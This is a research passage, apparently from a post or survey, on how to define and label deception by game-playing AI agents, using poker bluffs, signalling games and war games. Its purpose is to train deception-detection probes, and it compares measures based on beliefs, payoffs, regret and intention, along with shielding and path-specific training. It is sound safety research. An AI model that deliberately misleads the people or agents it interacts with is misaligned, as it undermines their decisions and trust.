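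*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a related proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, in which a signal's meaning comes from the situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. Firefly mates both gain by finding each other, so the flash means "mate" and is false when a predator sends it. The proposal works well for fireflies but not for two-player poker. In the one-bet game, the players' payoffs always add up to 2. They therefore never both gain from player 2 knowing the card, so on this account a bet has no meaning that could be false.

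One commenter on the post argues that the mistake is to look only at the probability of the true state. Suppose an object is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses give the right direction, and the rest, who want to hinder the search, give the opposite one. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the searcher walks away from the object. Sobel's comparison with other available messages handles this case correctly, because "north" would have raised the probability of the truth to 2/3.

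We can also recreate the firefly puzzle in poker by describing the hidden facts in more detail. If we split player 1's queens into those it will bet and those it will check, each kind has a prior probability of 1/4. After a bet, the probability that player 1 holds a queen it was going to bet rises to 1/3, so player 2 has apparently moved closer to the truth.

Another commenter's example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and that the other 2% are evil and lie. You ask a stranger, who happens to be an evil liar, whether they are good, and they say yes. Your probability for "evil liar" rises from 2% to about 4%, which is slightly more accurate, but your probability that the stranger is evil falls from 51% to about 4%. If you are deciding whether to make friends with them, the second change matters far more. Similarly,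 player 2's decision depends on the card, not on how player 1's random choice came out. A labeller should therefore leave the agent's own randomness out of the hidden fact.

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) call a trait deceptive if its function is to cause the same representational state in the receiver as some model would, but with false content, by partly copying the model. A stick insect's shape, for example, has the function of making predators take the insect for a branch. A bet with a queen is similar because it puts player 2 in the same state as a bet with an ace. It is less clear that this state has false content, because player 2 ends up 2/3 confident of an ace, and a definition built for representations that are either true or false doesn't settle whether a well-judged confidence of 2/3 is false.

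### Bluffing as part of the rules

*The Moral Poker Face* calls bluffing a type of deception, even in poker, where everyone at the table knows that bluffing is part of the game. László Mérő argued from game theory and Kantian ethics that bluffing is permissible in everyday life, and the paper replies that people in everyday situations lack the shared knowledge that poker players have. That knowledge helps to explain why a bluff in poker is permissible, which is a separate question from whether it deceives.

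That knowledge also doesn't remove the effect on beliefs. Player 2 knows that bluffing is allowed and how often player 1 bluffs, and it uses all of that information to reach its belief of 1/3, but it still doesn't know the card. Fallis and Lewis say that deception should be possible at the poker table even if the receiver knows that the sender is engaged in it. They also point out that a big bet can work without fully convincing the opponent, by creating enough doubt to make them fold.

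### Deception that needs a flawed reasoner

Ettinger and Jehiel keep the stricter meaning of deception, which they define as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and take advantage of them. They consider players who do reason badly. These "coarse" players know how an opponent behaves on average but not how that behaviour varies between situations. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a person's situation affects what they do.

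Their main example is a zero-sum game that two players, Row and Column, play twice. The table shows what Row wins and Column loses in each round of the 2-by-2 version that Sobel prints.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |

If both players are fully rational, Row plays U with probability 7/9 and Column plays L with probability 4/9 in each round. Row then wins an average of 70/9 (about 7.8) over the two rounds. Neither player can do better by trying to create a false impression in round one.

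Now suppose that half of all Row players are rational and half are coarse. In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel construct, coarse Rows play U in both rounds, while rational Rows play U and then D. Column, who is also coarse, knows only the averages: coarse Rows always play U, and rational Rows play U half the time. When Column sees U in round one, it calculates

P(coarse | U) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

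The correct probability is 1/2, because both kinds of Row open with U. Column's error leads it to expect another U with probability ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ = 5/6. It therefore expects to lose an average of about 3.7 by playing R and about 4.2 by playing L, so it plays R. A rational Row then plays D and wins 7. With the correct belief, Column would have expected U half the time and played L.

Over the two rounds, a rational Row wins 12 and a coarse Row wins 8. Column loses 10 on average, but could have limited that to about 7.8 by playing the ordinary equilibrium strategy.

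This error differs from player 2's uncertainty in the one-bet game. Every time it plays, Column comes to believe that Row is probably coarse, though only half the Rows are. Its beliefs therefore don't average to the prior, although they would if it applied Bayes' rule to Row's real policy. Sobel also counts a rational Row's opening U as deceptive, because opening with D would have revealed that Row was rational. The two accounts disagree only when the observer makes no mistake.

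People seem to fall for tactics like Row's. In Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, some senders gained trust by telling the truth until a key period and then lied. Malevolent senders used this tactic about a quarter of the time, and it earned more on average than the other strategies they used. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the key period. The standard equilibrium does not predict these results, but a model in which three-quarters of subjects reason coarsely fits them.

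*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) instead mixes players who follow simple rules with sophisticated ones. Its main example is D-Day. The Allies send a message about whether they will attack Calais or Normandy, and the Germans then choose which to defend. The message does not itself affect payoffs. Attacking an undefended Calais is worth *a* to the Allies, where *a* > 1, attacking an undefended Normandy is worth 1, and attacking a defended place is worth 0. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. If everyone is fully rational, the Germans ignore the message and the Allies earn *a*/(1 + *a*) on average.

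Crawford adds senders who always tell the truth or always lie, and receivers who always believe the message or always assume the opposite. Sophisticated players know how common each type is and choose the best response. Suppose a is 1.4, and 45% of receivers are believers, 15% assume the opposite and 40% are sophisticated. If sophisticated senders are rare enough, they announce Calais and attack Normandy. Believers defend Calais, and so do sophisticated receivers, because the senders who always lie or always tell the truth all attack Calais and a loss there is worse. The attack succeeds 85% of the time, so a sophisticated sender's average payoff is 0.85, compared with 0.58 if everyone were fully rational. Only the believers are deceived, since sophisticated receivers know the attack might come at Normandy and choose to defend Calais anyway.

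If sophisticated players are common in both roles, they randomise in a way that cancels the gains from fooling anyone. Every type of sender then earns a/(1 + a) on average, and every type of receiver loses the same amount. Crawford suggests that over time the share of sophisticated players would grow until the population was in or near this state.

### Labels for agents trained by self-play

In self-play, a network plays a vast number of games against copies of itself. Crawford remarks that, with enough repetition in a stable setting, "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium". If training reaches an equilibrium, a labeller who follows Kartik and colleagues would mark every decision as non-deceptive and have no positive examples for a probe. Real training usually stops short of an exact equilibrium, which would leave some positive examples, but these would be cases where one copy misjudges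 another's policy and would not include many ordinary bluffs.

Ettinger and Jehiel give a reason why errors might survive training. In their equilibrium, players have finished learning but still can't tell some situations apart because their records are limited. A network that treats different positions alike could make similar mistakes however long it trained. A labeller would then need to measure the opposing network's actual beliefs, which is harder than applying Bayes' rule to a known policy.

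The table separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of bad reasoning. The second row is a new case where player 2 thinks that player 1 bets with a queen only a quarter of the time. Each number is the probability of the truth, which is that player 1 has a queen in the first two rows and that the player Row is rational in the third.

| Action | Before the action | Correct belief after it | Observer's belief after it |
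|---|---|---|---|
| Queen's bet, opponent knows the policy | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Queen's bet, opponent expects too few bluffs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Rational Row's opening U | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Under the stricter definition, only the drop from the third column to the fourth counts as deception, so a bet with a queen is deceptive against the misinformed opponent but not against the well-informed one. A network that has no information about which opponent it faces will have the same activations in both cases, so no probe on those activations could distinguish the deceptive bet from the other. Under Sobel's definition, both bets get the same label, because either opponent would have been certain of the queen after a check.

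## Deception as a gain or a loss in payoff

Kartik and colleagues count something as deception only if the sender exploits the false belief as well as causing it. Exploitation should show up in the payoffs, which are easier to measure than beliefs because the simulator records every chip. A researcher could therefore try to label actions from payoffs alone, in one of three ways:

- Gain: the action earns the agent more, on average, than its other actions would have.
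- Loss: the action leaves the opponent with less, on average, than the agent's other actions would have.
- Charade, a term from Sobel: the agent would do better with a different action if the opponent knew the truth.

### Who gains from the queen's bet

The table shows how many more chips player 1 earns by betting than by checking. If player 2 calls with probability c, the difference is 2 − 4c for a queen and 2c for an ace. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains.

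| Player 2's response to a bet | Queen | Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a quarter of the time | +1 | +0.5 |
| Calls half the time (equilibrium) | 0 | +1 |
| Calls three-quarters of the time | −1 | +1.5 |
| Knows the card and responds to it | −2 | 0 |

At equilibrium, the gain and loss labels are wrong for both bets. The bluff with the queen gains player 1 nothing and loses player 2 nothing, while the honest bet with the ace gains player 1 a chip at player 2's expense. A probe trained on these labels might learn to detect strong hands instead of deception.

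The zero also arises in other games, because actions that a player mixes in equilibrium always earn the same. Any bluff that a player makes only some of the time in equilibrium therefore gains nothing over the alternative. Real agents are seldom exactly at equilibrium, but payoff is hardly a better guide to deception there, because it depends on the opponent. The queen's bet gains a chip against an opponent who calls too rarely and loses one against an opponent who calls too often, although player 1's policy is the same in both cases.

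Measuring the gain from the whole policy would show that bluffing raises player 1's payoff. But player 1 wins the extra chips when it holds an ace and player 2 calls, so a researcher can't use this gain to identify which bets were bluffs.

### Charades and bluffs

The bottom row of the table is the test for a charade. An opponent who knows the card always calls a bet made with the queen and folds to one made with the ace. Player 1 would then do better by checking the queen than by betting it, so betting it is a charade. With the ace, betting and checking both earn 2 chips, so neither is a charade.

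In symbols, action m is a charade in state θ if some other action n satisfies

U₁(θ, m, y(θ, m)) < U₁(θ, n, y(θ, n)),

where U₁ is the agent's payoff and y(θ, m) is the reply of an opponent who knows θ. The real opponent's calling frequency appears nowhere in this condition, so the queen's bet gets the same label against every opponent, in or out of equilibrium. A researcher can work the label out from the rules of the game, although in a long game that means solving the rest of it as if the agent's cards were face up.

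Sobel defines a bluff as a charade that is also deceptive, meaning it leaves the opponent with worse beliefs than another action would have. The queen's bet meets both conditions. He adds that in two-player zero-sum games, an informed player who mixes strategies in equilibrium is bluffing except in unusual cases.

Both conditions are necessary, because a charade need not deceive anyone. Suppose a degree adds nothing to a worker's productivity, but only able workers find it worth getting. An able worker would not get one if employers could see ability directly, so getting the degree is a charade. Yet employers who see the degree conclude, correctly, that the worker is able.

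An action can also deceive without being a charade. Sobel finds no charades in equilibrium when messages have no direct effect on the sender's payoff, because every message would then earn the sender the same if the receiver already knew the truth. In a game, an agent with a turn to spare could mislead its opponent with a move that doesn't reduce its own payoff, and the charade label would miss it.

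Slow-playing an unbeatable hand, or checking it to look weak and draw bets later, can go unlabelled for a similar reason. An opponent who knew the hand would put in no more chips, so the agent would win the same pot whether it bet or checked. Sobel does count this kind of underbidding as a bluff in a model of auctions, where strong bidders sometimes "sandbag". For poker, a labeller could count ties in payoff as charades. The ace's ordinary bet would then also be a charade, but not a bluff, because it improves player 2's beliefs.

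The labels diverge further with the altered deck, where player 1 bets every hand and player 2 always folds. Betting a queen then gains player 1 two chips, costs player 2 the same two chips, and is a charade. Whether it is also a bluff depends, as before, on what player 2 would have believed if player 1 had checked, which never happens.

### When deception does damage

Sobel's own measure of harm is narrower than the loss label. A message m is damaging in state θ if some other message n would have led the receiver to a better decision:

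U₂(θ, y(m)) < U₂(θ, y(n)),

where y(m) is the receiver's actual response to m. The message itself does not appear in the receiver's payoff U₂, so it can do harm only by changing what the receiver does.

Sobel makes this assumption to set aside harm that has nothing to do with deception. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Keeping any of it leaves the other player worse off than a more generous split would, but doesn't deceive them. A strong chess move also hurts the opponent, even though both players can see the whole board. A loss label would mark both as deceptive, along with most good play in any competitive game.

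With the assumption in place, deception and damage line up closely. In a 2023 talk, Sobel matched several definitions of deception to the kinds of receiver they harm. He calls one belief more damaging than another, for a given family of receivers, if it never leaves any of them better off and leaves at least one worse off. Three of the matches are useful here:

| How the beliefs compare | Receivers for whom the belief is more damaging |
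|---|---|
| Strongly deceptive: the better belief lies on the straight line from the worse one to certainty of the truth | Receivers with any preferences at all |
| Deceptive in Sobel's ordinary sense | Receivers with one right action for each state, who earn nothing from any other |
| The worse belief makes a good offer look less likely to be good, or a bad one more likely | Receivers who accept or reject an offer |

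Conversely, a belief that is more damaging for every receiver in the family must also be more deceptive in the corresponding sense. Sobel concludes that the right definition of deception depends on what the receiver has to decide, and treats harm as a consequence of deception rather than part of its meaning. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission counts a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on consumers.

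After a bet, player 2 is the kind of receiver who accepts or rejects an offer. When player 1 holds a queen, the less likely player 2 thinks this is, the less willing player 2 is to make the profitable call.

But the result does not carry over to a comparison between betting and checking, because a poker bet changes the stakes as well as the opponent's beliefs. An opponent who calls three-quarters of the time earns 3 chips from the queen's deceptive bet, compared with 2 after a check. The ace's bet costs player 2 a chip at equilibrium even though it is not deceptive.

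Betting a queen has two effects on player 2's payoff. If player 2 knows the card, the bet is a mistake that raises the payoff from 2 chips to 4. At equilibrium player 2 doesn't know the card and calls only half the time, which brings the average back down to 2. The deception therefore costs player 2 two chips, but the loss label records only the sum of the two effects, which is zero.

Harm would be an unreliable guide to deception even without this problem. Sobel allows for deception that benefits the receiver, as when a doctor withholds painful details of a terminal diagnosis. He also proves that when sender and receiver have identical interests, no equilibrium message is damaging. A label based on harm would therefore miss any deception in equilibrium between teammates who share a reward.

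### Regret

A regret measure compares what the opponent earned with what it would have earned by acting on different information. If the agent's move is the same in both cases, any change the move makes to the stakes cancels out.

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, take the listener's beliefs before the interaction as the point of comparison:

regret = reward from acting on the prior − reward from acting on the updated beliefs.

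Positive regret means the speaker was deceptive, and negative regret means it was altruistic. (The paper's formula has the two terms in the opposite order, which doesn't fit this description.) In the one-bet game, a player 2 who still gave the queen a probability of 1/2 after a bet would always call. The table compares that player with the equilibrium player, who calls half the time.

| Card player 1 bets | Player 2 acts on the prior | Player 2 acts on updated beliefs | Regret |
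|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ace | −2 | −1 | −1 |

As a poker player would expect, the bluff counts as deceptive and the honest bet as helpful. The signs stay the same for any calling frequency below 1.

Abdulhai and colleagues also describe their measure as whether the listener would have been better off never interacting with the speaker. The two may be equivalent for someone hearing about a house, but they differ in poker. Without a bet, player 2 would have won 2 chips from the queen, the same as its average after the bet, so its regret would be zero. A labeller therefore has to keep the bet in place and change only the beliefs.

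Some changes in belief still produce no regret. Suppose that three-quarters of the cards are aces and the rest are queens, and that player 1 bets every ace and half the queens. A bet lowers the probability player 2 should assign to a queen from 1/4 to 1/7, but player 2 would fold with either probability, so the regret is zero. This is a flaw only if a misleading move that changes nobody's decision should count as deception.

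People seem to put more weight on beliefs than on payoffs when they judge deception. Abdulhai et al. had 50 people rate how deceptive a speaker was in a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues. For the house sale, the ratings correlated at 0.34 with regret about payoffs, 0.67 with a version based on beliefs, and 0.70 with a combination of the two. The order was the same in the other settings, though the correlations were lower. The raters were judging conversations, so this is only weak evidence about how they would judge play without language.

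The formalism does not require conversation, however. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a listener by the states it considers possible, its available actions, its rewards, its observations and its current belief. The listener updates that belief by Bayes' rule, using its own model of how the speaker behaves, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the paper's experiments, the observation is a sentence and the listener assumes that stated facts are very probably true. In poker, the observation would be a bet, and player 1's actual policy would replace that assumption.

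The 2025 paper also has a measure called "deceptive regret", but this measure doesn't use payoffs. It adds up how far the listener's beliefs move after each utterance, in any direction. A bet with the ace and a bet with the queen would get the same score, because both move the probability of a queen from 1/2 to 1/3. Abdulhai and colleagues point out this weakness and prefer a measure of how much further from the truth the beliefs end up.

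### Regret against a deeper reasoner

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, present ℵ-IPOMDP, a framework for agents that model one another to a limited depth. A player at one level can simulate players at lower levels but can't understand those at higher levels. The victim's regret is the gap between what it earns and what it would earn if it reasoned one level deeper than the deceiver.

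They demonstrate this with a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round a sender offers a share of 1 unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver knows of two sorts of sender. Some make random offers, and the others start with low offers but raise them when the receiver refuses. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver's best policy is to accept whatever that sender offers.

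A deeper sender exploits this policy through its offers alone. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which persuades the receiver that the sender is random. It then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver continues to accept them because a random sender is no less likely to make a low offer than a high one. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

In the one-bet game, a deeper reasoner would know how often player 1 bluffs, but not which card it holds. At equilibrium, player 2 already knows this frequency, so this kind of regret is zero and the ordinary bluff is not labelled deceptive. The misinformed player 2, who thinks that player 1 bets only a quarter of its queens, always folds. Player 1 can then bet every hand and take the whole pot, while a player 2 who understood this would call every time and average 1 chip. The misinformed player's regret is therefore 1 chip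 a hand, all of it from misjudging player 1's policy, as the stricter definitions of deception require.

A victim can't calculate this regret because it doesn't know what it is missing, so Alon and colleagues estimate it as the reward the victim received minus the reward it expected. Over many hands, the estimate works reasonably well in the one-bet game. The player 2 who always folds expects to receive 0.75 chips a hand because it thinks player 1 will check its queens, but it receives nothing.

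The estimate is badly wrong for single hands. A player 2 at equilibrium expects 0.5 chips a hand, but averages 2 when player 1 bluffs with a queen and −1 when player 1 bets honestly with an ace. The estimate would therefore miss the bluffs and label the honest bets as deception. It could help show that one agent is exploiting another, but it would be a poor source of labels for individual decisions.

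### Deceptive signals in a fair arrangement

Skyrms's account combines beliefs with payoffs. As Martínez describes it, a sender deceives if its signal is misleading and earns the sender more than it would have got if the receiver had known the true state. In Skyrms's mating game, when land and amphibious females share a signal, a female of either type gains 8 because the male is uncertain of her type, and he loses 2.

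The benefit condition becomes ambiguous when actions cost something. The queen's bet earns an average of 0 at equilibrium and would earn −2 if player 2 knew the card, but in that case player 1 would check instead and also earn 0. The bluff therefore benefits player 1 only if we assume that player 1 bets in both cases. The ace's bet meets the benefit condition with or without that assumption, because it earns 3 chips at equilibrium and any action would earn 2 against an informed opponent. The belief condition has to rule it out.

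Martínez objects that even a misleading signal that benefits the sender can be part of a cooperative arrangement. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly designing a channel that carries limited information about the state to the receiver's action. Each prefers a channel that suits its own payoffs, and here no channel is best for both. The female's best arrangement gives her an average of 10 and the male about 8.7, while the male's best gives him 10 and her about 4.7.

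One natural compromise is halfway between these, with averages of about 7.3 for her and 9.3 for him. The females can achieve it with three signals, which bring the male to land, water or the beach:

| Female | Land signal | Water signal | Beach signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| Amphibious | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Aquatic | 0 | 100% | 0 |

When an amphibious female sends the beach signal, the male's probability for her true type falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and she gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would get from a male who knew her type. The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's account, although the arrangement is an exact compromise between the two players. It makes the male's beliefs less accurate by the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scoring rules, so Fallis and Lewis's stricter test for misleading signals does not remove the problem. Martínez adds that the receiver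 also has power, since it can withhold the actions the sender wants. He argues that if the arrangement that favours the female is manipulation, the one that favours the male is too.

The example is less troubling for agents trained to win because, as Martínez acknowledges, the compromise is not an equilibrium. Land females would do better to send the beach signal every time, so self-interested agents would drift away from the compromise. The example matters more for agents held to an arrangement that a designer chose, because labelling each signal separately would then class some signals as deceptive even though both sides might have agreed to the scheme in advance.

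The blog post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts that conclusion but still calls individual signals deceptive. It argues that a signal can be shaped either to help the receiver see what matters for its decision or to control that decision, and that this difference remains even when both sides benefit from communicating. Payoffs alone would not show which kind of signal the amphibious female sent, since she gets 10 either way.

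## Deception as something the agent aims at

Labels computed from beliefs or payoffs depend only on an action's effects, but an action can mislead by accident. Many agents take random actions during training to discover moves they would otherwise never try. Suppose that player 1 in the one-bet game has learned to bet every ace and check every queen, but one time in ten an exploration rule picks between betting and checking at random. Player 1 then bets 95% of its aces and 5% of its queens. A player 2 who knows this will see a bet, infer that the probability of a queen is 1/20, and fold, even when player 1 holds a queen.

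A second agent might have no exploration rule but learn to bet the same 95% of aces and 5% of queens. Its bets would have the same effects on player 2's beliefs and on both players' payoffs, so every label discussed so far applies to both agents or to neither, even though the first agent's bluffs come from a random number generator.

Trained agents can also make moves by accident. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNash, a program that reached human expert level at Stratego. The last step of its network gives every action some probability above zero, so the trained policy included occasional mistakes. The team filtered out unlikely actions, both in training and in play.

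Fallis and Lewis hold that any account of deception must exclude cases where the receiver is misled by mistake or by accident. *Functional Analysis of Human Deception* follows them, though it notes that some philosophers disagree and cites Mele, who allows that someone can deceive their son by mistake. Accounts of deception traditionally exclude accidents by requiring an intention to mislead. Applying this requirement to a neural network calls for a definition of intention that a researcher can test.

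### Belief and intention defined from behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and others had developed for structural causal games. These are diagrams whose arrows show which chance events and decisions influence which others, together with the probabilities and payoffs. In such a game, S deceives T about a proposition if:

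1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Their main example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T does not attack, and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues study, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

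Under the definition, T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false. When a weak S defends, T does not attack. T would also not have attacked if it had seen that S was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong.

S intentionally causes an outcome if some alternative policy would be just as good for S with that outcome guaranteed. Here the outcome is that T does not attack, and the alternative is the honest policy of retreating when weak. The table gives a weak S's payoffs.

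| Weak S's action | T attacks only after a retreat | T never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

If S were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would do better to retreat, so preventing the attack was its reason for defending. The third condition also holds, because S defends whatever its type, and so its behaviour doesn't show a belief that it is strong or that it is weak.

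All three conditions hold, so a weak S deceives T by defending. But S always defends, so seeing it defend leaves T's probability that S is strong at the prior of 0.9, and by that standard the action does not mislead T. S has only kept T from learning the truth. The definition also requires only that S aim at T's decision, not that it aim at the false belief behind it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea of intention more fully. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If the money were guaranteed, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car's destruction were guaranteed, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The definition excludes side effects by counting only the smallest set of outcomes that,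 if guaranteed, would make an alternative action just as good.

Under this last requirement, the standard example of a bluff, betting a queen in the one-bet game, is not deceptive at equilibrium. Betting a queen there earns no more than checking it, so the honest policy of checking every queen is already just as good without guaranteeing any outcome. Player 1 therefore does not intend player 2 to fold. If player 2 called slightly less often, player 1 would intend the fold when making the same bet. The label on an agent trained close to equilibrium would therefore depend on small errors in its opponent's play.

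The belief condition is also coarse. Player 2 would fold if it saw an ace and call if it saw a queen, so the condition treats player 2 as believing "ace" whenever it folds and "queen" whenever it calls. But player 2 calls at random half the time, so two identical bets with a queen can get different labels even though player 2's probability of an ace is 2/3 after both.

Whether the definition excludes the exploring agent's bluffs depends on how the researcher draws the diagram. If the exploration rule is a chance event that overrides the agent's decision, player 2 would have folded on those hands whatever the agent had decided. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it can't influence, so the bluff is unintentional. If the rule is part of the agent's policy, the fold counts as intended, because checking the queen would be as good as betting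 it only if player 2 were sure to fold. A simulator can record when an exploration rule takes over, but it can't do this for DeepNash, whose unlikely mistakes come from the same output as its good moves.

### Detecting and preventing deception in two small games

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that searches every possible setting of a game for one in which the conditions hold. They then trained S with a simple form of reinforcement learning, keeping T's policy fixed, and compared two ways of preventing deception.

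Path-specific objectives remove the arrow from S's action to T's decision during training, so S can't learn to influence T. Shielding starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better-performing one only if the program finds no deception in the new policy.

In the war game, S learned the deceptive policy when neither method was used and the best honest policy when either was. The two methods gave different results in the second game. S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to T, which then bets on the number. S usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten it gains more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). T does best to follow the report even if S misreports on those occasions. With shielding, S again learned the best honest policy. With path-specific objectives, it learned nothing useful, because it could gain only by influencing T, and removing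 the arrow had ruled out honest reports along with false ones.

These results are a proof of concept, as Sahbane and colleagues say. Each game lasts one step, and its best policies are easy to work out by hand. In a large game, checking every setting would be impractical. Shielding also requires an honest policy to start from. A poker policy that never bluffs is easy to write down, but it is much less clear what an honest Stratego policy would be.

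### What a bluff is for

Fireflies that mislead their prey presumably have no intentions about what the prey believes, so biologists need another way to distinguish deception from accident. Most require that the sender benefit. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) appeal to function instead. The function of a trait is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

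On the functional account, a trait or behaviour is deceptive if its function is to misinform another animal or keep it from learning something, and it succeeds. If a capuchin monkey wrongly thinks a predator is near and gives an alarm call, it misinforms the group but does not deceive it, since such calls exist because they are often correct. Krstić favours this account partly because it covers deception without a signal, which makes it easier to apply to moves in a game.

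In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of natural selection. The functional question is then whether training reinforced an action because opponents responded to a false belief. The comparison with biology is close, because DeepNash's training algorithm builds on an equation from evolutionary game theory called the replicator dynamics, which Fallis and Lewis also use to judge whether a misleading signal is an accident. If π(a) is the probability of action a and Q(a) is its average payoff, then

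dπ(a)/dτ = π(a) × [Q(a) − Σ π(b) Q(b)],

where τ is training time and the sum gives the agent's average payoff over all its actions. An action becomes more common when it earns more than this average.

In the one-bet game, a queen earns 2 − 4c more by betting than by checking, where c is again the chance that player 2 calls. The probability x of betting it therefore changes at the rate

dx/dτ = x(1 − x)(2 − 4c).

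If player 2 calls less than half the time, bets with the queen become more common because player 2 folds. It folds because it estimates that an ace is likely. By the functional standard, these bets serve to mislead.

At equilibrium, c is 1/2 and the rate of change is zero, so training no longer reinforces the bluff. Fallis and Lewis face the same problem with one of their signals, and reply that being part of an equilibrium is a good explanation of why a behaviour persists. In games like this one, learning can also cycle around the equilibrium, with bluffs becoming more common at one stage and less common at the next. A labeller would therefore do better to look at the whole course of training than at its latest update.

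Fallis and Lewis also give an example of a misleading signal that could be an accident. The signal lowers the receiver's probability of the truth from 1/2 to 1/3, as the queen's bet does, and it earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver had known the truth. But the sender averages 4.5 across the signals it uses in that state, because one of them earns 12, so the misleading signal would become rarer under the replicator dynamics.

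Even then, whether the sender counts as deceptive depends on its history. Its full strategy earns an average of 8.3, which is better than always revealing the truth (6) but worse than revealing nothing (12). The sender would therefore have had a reason to adopt the strategy if it used to reveal everything, but not if it used to reveal nothing. This is a serious problem for training probes, because two networks with identical weights have identical activations. If they reached those weights by different routes, then under the functional account one could count as deceptive and the other as merely mistaken.

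*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, proposes three signs of strategic behaviour that a researcher can observe without knowing the history. The behaviour becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the agent, it recurs in similar situations, and interventions show that it works through the receiver's beliefs and actions. The exploring agent does not show the first sign, since it bets 5% of its queens however often player 2 folds. The survey's definition of deception leaves out intention but compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, so a labeller would still need a way to decide what a network believes.

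### Two tests

Both approaches suggest experiments that break the link between the agent's action and the opponent's response. In the one-bet game, player 2 acts only after a bet, so the experiment should break the link between the bet and player 2's beliefs. Player 2 then keeps its original belief after a bet and always calls, as in the regret comparison.

The simpler test keeps the agent's policy fixed and measures how the value of the action changes. The table shows how many more chips player 1 earns by betting than by checking.

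| Bet | Player 2 learns from the bet | Player 2 ignores what the bet reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Queen, at equilibrium | 0 | −2 |
| Ace, at equilibrium | +1 | +2 |
| Queen, exploring agent | +2 | −2 |

Under the test, the equilibrium bluff loses 2 chips of value and the ace's bet gains 1, so the test, like regret, shows which of them depended on misleading player 2. It takes little compute and works on single decisions. But the accidental bluff loses 4 chips, more than the equilibrium bluff, because player 2 would otherwise have folded every time. The test can therefore show that an action worked by misleading, but not that the agent learned it for that reason.

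To find that out, a researcher could retrain the agent from the start against an opponent that ignores what bets reveal. With c equal to 1, the equation becomes dx/dτ = −2x(1 − x), so learned bets with the queen disappear. Bets with the ace survive because they now earn more. The exploring agent's bluffs also survive, because the exploration rule produces them regardless of what they earn. Labelling only the bets that disappear as deceptive would be correct in all three cases.

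Retraining resembles a behavioural test that Ward and colleagues propose, under which an agent intended an outcome if its policy changes when that outcome is guaranteed. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the right-hand end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. Both agents could see where the coin was, but a poker network that has finished training may have no information about how its opponent will respond, so it can't adapt and would appear to intend nothing. With retraining, the learning process can adapt instead, although any intention this reveals belongs to the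 learning process as much as to the network.

The retraining test has weaknesses of its own:

- **Honest signals disappear too.** In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, breaking the link removed truthful reports as well as false ones. A labeller would have to combine the test with a measure of whether the action misled.
- **The replacement response matters.** If player 2 kept calling half the time at random, the rate of change would be zero, and retraining would give no reason for the bluffs either to stay or to go.
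- **It can miss bluffs that exploit what the opponent already believed.** With three aces to every queen, player 2 folds whether or not it learns from bets, so player 1 would still learn to bet its queens. The test finds no deception, while the definition used by Sahbane and colleagues does, because player 2 acts as though it had seen an ace and player 1 bets the queen to make it fold.
- **It labels kinds of action, not single decisions.** A retrained Stratego agent would play different games and might never reach the position in question. The researcher must decide in advance which moves count as the same behaviour.

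### Mental-state words

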